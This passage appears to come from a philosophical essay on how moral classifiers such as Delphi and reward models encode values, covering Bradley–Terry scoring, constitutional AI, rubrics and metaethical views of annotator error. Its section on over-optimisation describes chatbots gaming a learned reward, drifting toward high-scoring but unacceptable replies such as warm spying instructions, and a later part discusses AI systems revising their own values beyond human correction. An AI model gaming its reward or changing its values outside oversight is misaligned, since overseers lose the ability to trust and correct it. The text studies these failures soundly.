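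The survey comparison fits the Norm Bank better than it fits Delphi. A survey reports what share of a given population holds an opinion, but Delphi answered "it's wrong" without mentioning a population. For expressivists, this matters because "most American crowdworkers would call it wrong" reports other people's attitudes, while people use "it's wrong" to express their own. Much of the objection would disappear if Delphi's answers took the first form. The marbles comparison depends on independent errors, but the annotators were mostly educated white Americans, so their errors may be correlated.

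Delphi's makers changed how they presented it. According to the Carnegie Council, the website gained a disclaimer within days and then a set of terms with three boxes to tick. The 2022 revision of the paper still states that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time, whereas the journal version presents the same figure as how often its predictions match crowdworkers' labels. The test for bias kept a prescriptive standard, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any disagreement as an error, whatever annotators might think.

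If Delphi can judge new cases, it may have picked up some general principles. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, looked for them by adapting questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above religious and communal values, and care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. Fraser and colleagues had expected this from the annotators' backgrounds, since younger Americans tend to answer similarly. On a scale of utilitarian thinking, Delphi agreed with every item about giving everyone's welfare equal weight, but with none about harming some people for the greater good.

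Some of the differences between values in the rankings may come from how Delphi handled words like "sometimes" and "rarely". Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire, no matter how Fraser and colleagues rephrased them, so they had to measure how reliably it rejected milder denials containing those words.

### From paired replies to a score

The data for a reward model are comparisons between replies, not verdicts on single acts. A developer collects requests, has a chatbot write two replies to each, and asks an annotator to choose one. The reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, r, for each pair of request and reply.

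For each pair, the network scores both replies, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability that the annotator would choose the one she did. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected one's, by an amount proportional to the probability the network had given to the rejected reply. That probability is 0.12 when the chosen reply leads by 2 and 0.73 when it trails by 1, so the network learns most from choices to which it had given a low probability. After many thousands of pairs, it can score replies that no annotator has seen.

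The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result for each request is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

### The missing zero

Bradley–Terry predictions and the trained chatbot both depend only on the differences between scores for replies to the same request. If we add 10 to the score of every reply to a request, the extra factor of exp(10/β) disappears when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The same is true if we add a different number for each request. So if a reply about snooping scores 3 and a reply about homework scores 2, that doesn't show that the first reply is better.

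Suppose a user asks how to read his partner's messages in secret, and the chatbot writes two replies equally often. One explains how to guess her passcode. The other explains how to install hidden software that also records her calls. Annotators choose the passcode reply as less harmful, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. With β at 1, the trained chatbot will give the passcode advice 73 per cent of the time and recommend the software 27 per cent of the time. The result is the same whether the scores are 5 and 4 or −5 and −6. Every annotator may have thought both replies were wrong, but they could not record that on the form.

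Delphi's comparisons have the same gap, as an example from Fraser and colleagues shows. Delphi ranked running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian would agree, and so would someone who thinks that killing is always wrong, so a ranking can't show that they disagree about whether the first act is permissible.

Developers can choose where to put zero, but they need a reason for their choice. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero, which is convenient for training but has no moral meaning. Developers could instead score a refusal as zero. This works for the snooping request, where anything worse than refusing is probably wrong, but refusing to tell someone how to stop heavy bleeding would itself be wrong.

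The most direct remedy is to ask annotators whether each reply is acceptable as well as which one they prefer. The developer can then estimate a threshold t from

P(annotator calls the reply acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − t)))

A reply at the threshold is one that half the annotators would accept. Each type of request may need its own threshold, since scores for different requests have no common zero.

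How much the missing zero matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. A chatbot that must give some reply only needs to pick the best one available, so adding a decent reply to the comparison would help more than finding the zero. But a filter that blocks wrongful replies, or a system that must tell a user when all his options are wrong, can't work from a ranking alone.

### Two systems side by side

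| | Delphi | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The verdict people would give on an act | The reply people would choose |
| Output | A class and a phrase | A number |
| Can call every option wrong | Yes | Not without a threshold |
| When labels split | Returns one verdict | Gives the replies similar scores |
| Main use | Answering queries | Training a chatbot |
| Accuracy | Agreement with labels or human raters | Share of new choices predicted correctly |

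Moral classifiers and reward models are more alike mathematically than the table suggests. Consider a classifier simpler than Delphi, with only the labels "wrong" and "not wrong". If six in ten annotators label an act "wrong", the network minimizes its loss by giving "wrong" a probability of 0.6. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this probability corresponds to a score of 0.41 for "wrong", with the score for "not wrong" fixed at zero. Such a classifier is in effect a reward model that compares every act with the same alternative. An act scores zero when annotators divide evenly, and showing that wrongness begins there would take a further argument.

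A moral classifier loses the disagreement among annotators only when it returns its most likely verdict. Delphi+ kept conflicting labels in its training data to accommodate different opinions, but users saw one answer. In a reward model, the size of the gap between two responses' scores partly reflects the disagreement, though the model combines the preferences of different groups of annotators by the Borda count.

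Moral classifiers and reward models also overlap in their uses. Jiang and colleagues had an older language model propose sentences for short stories, then used the classifier Delphi as a reward model, to pick the most morally positive ones. Readers rated the resulting stories 12 to 31 per cent higher than the best alternatives on measures such as care and fairness. A reward model with a threshold can likewise be used as a classifier.

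The highest accuracy a model can reach also differs between the two cases. InstructGPT's reward model predicted about 72 per cent of its own annotators' choices and about 70 per cent of other annotators' choices, compared with 92.8 per cent for Delphi. But InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so its reward model could not have scored much higher.

Both Delphi and reward models can be interpreted in cognitivist or expressivist terms. Delphi returns verdicts as statements, which its makers once called correct or incorrect. But Delphi's training only predicts what people will write, which is as useful for attitudes as for beliefs. The training doesn't estimate a hidden right answer or each annotator's reliability, as Dawid and Skene's model does. Reward models are described in terms of preference, but annotators often choose the reply they believe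 better meets a standard such as harmlessness.

Neither system has the consistency that both cognitivists and expressivists expect of moral judgments. Nothing in Delphi's training prevents it from condemning an act and permitting the same act when it is worded differently. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid version. It divides an act into parts, rephrases it, collects Delphi's verdict on each version and adds verdicts from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest conflicts. For "mass genocide for greater good", the other verdicts outweighed Delphi's approval of the part about achieving a greater good. The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate on morally charged trick questions and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank.

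### Written principles and rubrics

Developers have since given written principles a much larger role. In 2022 Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, which begins with a short list of principles in plain language. A chatbot drafts replies to harmful requests, criticises each draft against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the chatbot on the rewritten replies. Next, a language model picks which of two replies better fits a principle, and these choices replace human labels about harmlessness in training the reward model. In *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI described in 2024, developers train a chatbot to reason about the text of the company's safety policies, and a second model with access to the policies scores its answers.

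Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is far longer than the original list and gives reasons for its principles. Anthropic has Claude use it to write training examples and rank replies. Developers still use human comparisons, but moral labels now often come from a model applying a written text.

Such a text can work as a belief, a preference or an instruction, depending on the stage of the process. "Choose the reply that is less likely to help someone spy on a partner" is an instruction to the model that compares the replies. Its writers presumably oppose such spying, so on Hare's view it states a prescription that they accept. The model's choice between two replies is closest to a belief report, since it can be right or wrong about which reply would help a spy more. The developers then fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices as if they were preferences. The resulting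 score has no zero point to separate good replies from bad ones, even if the principle condemned both.

Coyne would call this extension, because the comparing model stands in for the authors. It doesn't settle what the authors' own judgments are. Anthropic leaves this open in the 2026 constitution, where it says it uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, with whatever metaethical status they turn out to have.

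A *rubric*, which lists criteria with points for each, divides the task further. A person or model checks which criteria a reply meets. A rubric for the snooping request might take off 8 points for instructions that would work without the partner's knowledge, add 5 for suggesting a conversation with her and add 3 for mentioning that spying may be illegal. Most of the checks are factual questions that graders can get wrong. The points express what the rubric's writer cares about and how much. This division resembles Gibbard's division of a judgment into a way the world might be and a plan for what to do. It helps a developer distinguish graders' disagreements about the facts from rubric writers' disagreements about values.

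Rubrics also have a zero, but a reply that scores zero isn't always morally neutral. A reply that gives instructions for spying on someone (−8), suggests a conversation (+5) and mentions the law (+3) would score 0, the same as an irrelevant reply about the weather. Adding up points lets good features offset a wrong, so if helping someone spy is wrong whatever else the reply contains, the rubric needs a rule that fails such replies outright.

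Training can remove the zero again, because many methods reward a reply according to how far its score is above or below the average for the same request. If a chatbot produces only two replies, bare instructions that score −8 and instructions with a suggestion and a warning that score 0, the average is −4. The second reply is 4 points above that, so the chatbot will learn to give it.

### Do language models express an average attitude?

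When a chatbot writes "Reading her messages would be wrong", it isn't obvious that the sentence expresses anyone's attitude. In the 2026 workshop paper *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas proposes that it expresses a compressed average of the human attitudes in the training data. On this view, which he calls *mechanical expressivism*, language models have no moral beliefs and don't track moral truths. He also argues that they treat minority views as noise, and that people who reason with their help will come to think more alike.

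The word "expressivism" doesn't fit a language model's moral sentences well. In Ayer's comparison, a yawn shows that the person yawning is bored, but a recording of the yawn doesn't show that the machine playing it is bored. Dogkas agrees that a language model has no feelings or commitments, so by his account its moral sentences are closer to recordings or predictions of other people's attitudes.

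His argument against moral belief relies on the claim that language models manipulate symbols without understanding them and have no causal connection to moral facts. If that rules out moral beliefs, it should also rule out beliefs about the boiling point of water, so it gives no reason to be an expressivist about a machine's moral sentences in particular. A realist could also reply that models are indirectly connected to moral facts. If moral facts have influenced what people write, and that writing has shaped the model, then moral facts have influenced the model too.

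The claim about averages is easier to test, and the evidence is mixed. Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's values resembled those expected of its annotators, and chatbots usually match the majority verdict on clear-cut scenarios. But the language models that Skorski and Landowska tested missed far fewer moral values in texts than the average annotator did. The chatbots in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* gave different reasons from people even when both reached the same verdicts. A constitution is also meant to move a chatbot away from the average of its training text and towards principles that a few people wrote.

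Training with a weak penalty threatens minority views more than averaging does. A chatbot that reproduced a sixty-to-forty division would give the minority's answer 40 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that a reward model learns from that division to score the majority's answer 0.41 higher, and a developer uses it to train a chatbot with a weak penalty, setting β at 0.1. If the chatbot began by giving both answers equally often, it will now give the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time. With β at 1, it would give the minority's answer 40 per cent of the time. Dogkas is right that training can silence a minority, but he describes this as inherent in statistical systems, whereas in this example it depends on β.

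## What a value model can be wrong about

Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on a question and, after training, a chatbot gives the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time. Whether this is an error depends on what the chatbot is supposed to get right. A value model makes a *prediction error* if it fails to predict the labels annotators give. It makes a *correction error* if it fails to predict what the same annotators would say after correcting their factual mistakes and inconsistencies. It makes an *endorsement error* if its verdicts don't match the attitudes that the person assessing it would endorse as better. It makes a *moral-fact error* if its verdicts don't match a moral fact.

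On every view, a value model can make prediction and correction errors, because what people say, or would say if they knew more, is an ordinary matter of fact. The views differ about the other two kinds of error.

| Error | Realist | Simple expressivist | Quasi-realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endorsement | Yes, if the better attitudes fit the moral facts | No, only a clash of attitudes | Yes |
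| Moral fact | Yes | No | Yes, as a moral judgment of her own |

The realist is only one kind of cognitivist. A cultural relativist also recognises errors about moral facts, but thinks those facts are about a culture's standards. An error theorist thinks every verdict of "wrong" is false. A simple expressivist such as Ayer can dislike the annotators' corrected attitudes and train a model on somebody else's, but he won't say the annotators were mistaken.

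A quasi-realist who thinks snooping is wrong can say that a model that permits it has missed a moral fact, because for her this is just a way of condemning what the model permits. Egan's objection concerns whether she can also think that a verdict would survive every improvement she endorses and still be false. On Blackburn's account of doubt, she can't think this about her own verdicts, but on Beddor's she can.

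### Four labels and what to do with them

Suppose an annotator opposes reading a partner's messages but clicks "not wrong" because the two boxes have swapped places. The realist would correct the label, or discard it if she can't be reached, because it doesn't report her belief. Both expressivists would do the same because it doesn't express her attitude. So even the simple expressivist wants a model to do more than predict clicks accurately, since a model that reproduced her slips would get better at that while becoming less accurate about her attitudes.

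Slips also distort scores. Suppose every annotator firmly prefers reply B to reply A, but one click in twenty is random. Half of the random clicks land on A, so A wins 2.5 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives B a lead of ln(97.5/2.5), or about 3.7, however strong the preference is. A developer can fix this by adding a slip rate to the model.

Spizzirri mentions a harder possibility, that annotators choose strategically to influence what the AI does later, and argues that no amount of extra behavioural data would reveal why they chose as they did. This argument is too pessimistic about accidental errors, since repeating the question will usually expose them. It is more plausible for strategic choices, because a strategic annotator can give the same answer every time.

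Another annotator ticks "wrong" because she doesn't know that the couple agreed to share their phones. On all three views, the developer should again tell her and ask for a new label. The developer can keep her first label, since it is still good evidence about couples who have no such agreement. If the model outputs "wrong" for the couple who do have one, that is a correction error, and the developer should retrain the model with the agreement stated in the item.

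The views begin to differ on how to treat a considered minority verdict. Nine annotators tick "not wrong" and one ticks "wrong". The one who disagrees knows the facts, answers consistently, and says the same a month later. On the belief-report model with even prior odds, a realist who thinks all ten are 60 per cent accurate should put the odds that she is mistaken at about 26 to 1. If the realist thinks she is 99 per cent accurate and the others are still 60 per cent accurate, the odds are 2.6 to 1 that she is right. The result depends almost entirely on her accuracy. The realist can't establish that from her agreement with the others, and so has to examine her reasons. If they are good, the realist should give her label more weight and train the model to follow it.

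The simple expressivist keeps the dissenting annotator's label as an accurate record of her attitude. He thinks a model is wrong about her if it predicts that she will side with the majority, and right if it shows a nine-to-one split. He sees no further question about which side is correct. If a chatbot needs a single policy, he has to choose a way of settling the conflict, such as a vote. The quasi-realist examines the reasons as the realist does. If they persuade him that the dissenter is right, he will say that the other nine annotators are mistaken and train the model accordingly. But a realist or quasi-realist who has given the annotators authority, in Coyne's sense, may still let the majority decide the policy.

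Finally, suppose all ten annotators tick "not wrong" and the model returns "wrong", with the explanation that the partner's friends wrote half of the messages and never agreed to let anyone else read them. This is a prediction error, but on every view the developer has a reason to show the explanation to the annotators before retraining the model. If the annotators change their labels, the model was right about what they would say on reflection, and the developer should keep the new labels.

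If the annotators understand the point and still tick "not wrong", a simple expressivist who wants the model to represent them will keep their labels and retrain it. He might instead keep the model as it is because he shares its verdict, but not because he thinks the annotators have made a mistake. A realist can think that the model has found a moral fact that all ten annotators missed. A quasi-realist can consider the friends' interests, come to disapprove of the snooping and say that the model is right. Both would then replace or overrule the labels. But they should be wary of the explanation, because developers train chatbots to write what people approve of, and bad reasons can persuade people.

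In these cases, the main practical difference is that the simple expressivist asks only whether the annotators' attitudes are informed and consistent, while the realist and the quasi-realist also ask whether those attitudes are any good.

### When training favours the wrong replies

These cases concern a model that only judges. Once developers use a learned score to train a chatbot, the chatbot may start writing replies that score highly because the score is wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the stage at which raising the learned score lowers the true one. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful when people optimise for it.

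*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show how this can happen. The example's numbers could describe three replies to a request for help reading a partner's messages. A kind refusal is acceptable to 90 per cent of careful readers, a lecture to 60 per cent, and warmly worded instructions to 40 per cent. The chatbot initially writes the refusal and the lecture 49 per cent of the time each, and the instructions 2 per cent. The reward model weights acceptability at 0.6 and something irrelevant, say warmth, at 0.4. The replies rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for warmth, so the refusal scores 0.62 overall, the lecture 0.48 and the instructions 0.64.

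The score works well on the replies the chatbot usually writes, because it ranks the refusal above the lecture. But the instructions, which the chatbot rarely writes, get the highest score. The table shows what the earlier formula for training on scores predicts in this case. A lower β means a weaker penalty for change.

| β | Average score | Average acceptability | Share of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
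| Before training | 0.55 | 74% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 82% | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 86% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 78% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 55% | 69% |
| 0.001 | 0.64 | 40% | nearly 100% |

At first the chatbot improves, because it switches from the lecture to the refusal. With a weaker penalty, it switches from the refusal to the instructions. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the problem.

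*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* summarises a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues found the same pattern. They used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators so that they could measure the "true" score exactly. As training moved the chatbot away from its starting point, the true score rose and then fell. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which developers trained a language model to score highly on a learned measure of positive sentiment. The model came to steer its text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

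*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes such failures to a shift in the kinds of replies the reward model has to score. Annotators' comparisons provide little information about replies unlike the ones they saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate. For example, if longer replies were usually better in the training data, the model may give high scores to very long replies that contain nothing useful.

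Not every flaw in a score causes a decline, and adding the same number to every score still changes nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research in which optimising an imperfect score led to steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, or immediate decline, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the score ranks bad replies above good ones, including replies the chatbot doesn't yet write.

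The simple expressivist has as much reason to worry about this as anyone. In the example, most careful readers reject the warm instructions, so a chatbot that always writes them fails by the annotators' own attitudes. On his view, a value model can predict every existing label correctly and still be wrong, because people's attitudes also apply to replies that nobody has labelled.

One remedy is to collect labels on the new replies and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), doing this repeatedly slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. The survey reports a similar decline with methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. New labels can only correct errors that annotators notice. If every annotator overlooks the friends who wrote the messages, the new labels will repeat the mistake, and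 training may make the chatbot repeat it in nearly every answer. Realists and quasi-realists can call that a moral error, but simple expressivists can object only if the annotators would change their minds if they learned more.

### Errors in real reward models

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models on moral and safety content, and examined five reward models in detail. In one test, the models scored two continuations of a story, one that followed a social norm and one that broke it, without being shown the norm. The five scored the norm-following version higher in 88.0 to 95.1 per cent of pairs. In another test, they scored the safe reply higher than the unsafe one in 84.0 to 92.2 per cent of pairs, and four of the five did worst on the topic of discrimination.

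Results on ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, show how easily we can mistake a problem with a test's format for a moral error by the model. One large model was right on only 39.4 per cent of the properly matched pairs about everyday morality. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to make the task explicit, its accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent. They warn against reading low scores on such questions as poor ethical judgment.

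Averages can hide errors too. Skywork-8B, one of the five, split almost evenly overall when choosing between sentences that fitted a stereotype and sentences that went against it. But it favoured the sentence that fitted the stereotype in about 64 per cent of the pairs about gender, and the sentence that went against it in about 60 per cent of the pairs about religion. The gender result was typical, as 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse.

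Whether this is an error depends on the standard. If the annotators who supplied the training data also favoured gender stereotypes, a model that favours them may be predicting the annotators' choices accurately. A simple expressivist would then need evidence that the annotators would drop the stereotypes if they learned more before calling the model mistaken. A realist or quasi-realist could just say that stereotyping is wrong. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested only the scores, so their results don't show how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

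Some differences between reward models come from the language models they are built on, not from annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same comparisons and settings, starting from two language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They then had the reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships lower.

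With about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000. Since the models were trained on the same labels, at most one of two conflicting rankings can match what the annotators would say. Even a simple expressivist should therefore see the gap as a sign of error, though praising freedom above love isn't necessarily a moral judgment.

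### Does a metaethical view make a system dangerous?

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) considers how systems built on different metaethical views might go wrong. An expressivist system could learn to predict approval and maximise it. It would adapt to different cultures but repeat their prejudices, and it would have no principled way to resolve conflicts between attitudes. A realist system might rigidly impose harmful policies because its list of moral facts was incomplete or mistaken. An error theorist's system might treat morality as a useful fiction and minimise some index of harm, with no principled way to detect when the index was misleading. A system that recognised several basic values with no common measure might be unable to decide in an emergency.

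These are real risks, but most of them don't follow from the metaethical views. Realist developers also train chatbots to maximise approval when they use reward models, and a quasi-realist would regard the resulting prejudices as mistakes. Rigidity comes from overconfidence, and a realist who thinks moral facts are hard to discover has a good reason to avoid overconfidence.

Lu draws on *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018), which compares two designs for an AI that gives moral advice. A realist adviser would work like a "moral microscope", revealing facts that people can't see unaided. But it could be wrong about, say, which patient should get a liver transplant, and there is no agreed way to check. An anti-realist adviser would be more like an automated food critic, with sophisticated opinions on matters of taste. Klincewicz and Frank think realism is riskier, but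 that anti-realism removes the reason for building an adviser, because users would have no reason to prefer its opinions to their own.

This underestimates what an anti-realist can gain from advice, since even a simple expressivist wants help finding factual mistakes and inconsistencies. Klincewicz and Frank themselves describe an experiment in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, participants preferred the gamble to the certainty that 400 would die. An adviser that pointed this out would be useful whatever morality is, although the inconsistency doesn't show which choice to give up. The adviser would need testing for the same fault, because Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Model Interpretability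 via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that reward models are also sensitive to how a question is framed.

### Is the choice between realism and quasi-realism idle?

Streumer thinks the remaining difference between expressivism and one kind of realism is unimportant. The four cases suggest that whether a developer is a realist or a quasi-realist makes little difference to labelling. A harder test is how each should respond to evidence that people's values have causes unconnected with moral truth.

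An *evolutionary debunking argument* holds that if natural selection gave people values that helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, then people's confidence in them is unjustified. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. For a realist developer, such an influence from evolution would be the worst failure of independence among annotators, because it could have misled all of them, and her too, in the same direction.

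Dale and Saad doubt that a quasi-realist is clearly safe from this argument, although she seems to escape it because she doesn't think moral judgments track independent facts. She wants to say, as realists do, that snooping would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, so she has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to her. They add that evolution might also have distorted people's judgments about metaethics.

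In *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, Blackburn answers a similar argument by Street. He is sure that happiness is better than misery, and evolution led him to value happiness, so he concludes that in this case it led him to a moral truth. He thinks we have to examine our values from within, as sailors repair Neurath's boat while at sea, and that demanding a view from outside all of them leads to scepticism about everything.

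Street objects that making badly mistaken values more coherent doesn't make them right. She also sees a difference between morality and perception. The explanation of why we evolved to notice logs depends on there being logs to trip over, but the explanation of why we value survival would work whether or not survival was valuable. This is a strong objection to a realist who thinks our judgments detect moral facts, but a weaker one to Blackburn, who never claimed that they do.

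So the choice makes some difference. A realist who accepts a general debunking argument should lose confidence in all her moral judgments, while a quasi-realist can reasonably doubt only those whose origins she disapproves of. But the realist can't use the general argument to decide which labels to change. Dale and Saad point out that even deciding to follow "the true moral theory" relies on a value judgment that the argument also calls into question. Narrower arguments are more useful. If annotators' distrust of outsiders comes from ancient rivalry between groups, a developer with any of the three views can tell them so and ask whether they still endorse that distrust.

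Dale and Saad also worry about AI systems that change their own values in response to debunking arguments. They think it is safer for a system to change too little than too much, because a bad response could make a safe system dangerous, whereas a good one wouldn't fix a system that was already dangerous. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that can act only with a high level of agreement. As a test, developers could give three versions of one model false evidence that the badness of early death is merely an evolved belief, then have them vote on whether to kill an imaginary person in exchange for a slightly bigger budget. If killing requires a unanimous vote, the parliament passes the test as long as one version votes against it.

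Dale and Saad acknowledge that inaction can be dangerous, for example when driving on a motorway. Caution about changing values is also less attractive if the starting values are bad, as they would be in a system trained by a slaveholding society. Dale and Saad want human overseers to be able to correct the system, but overseers from that society might see nothing to correct. Three versions of one model may share mistakes despite their different outlooks, just as 101 annotators from the same culture can.
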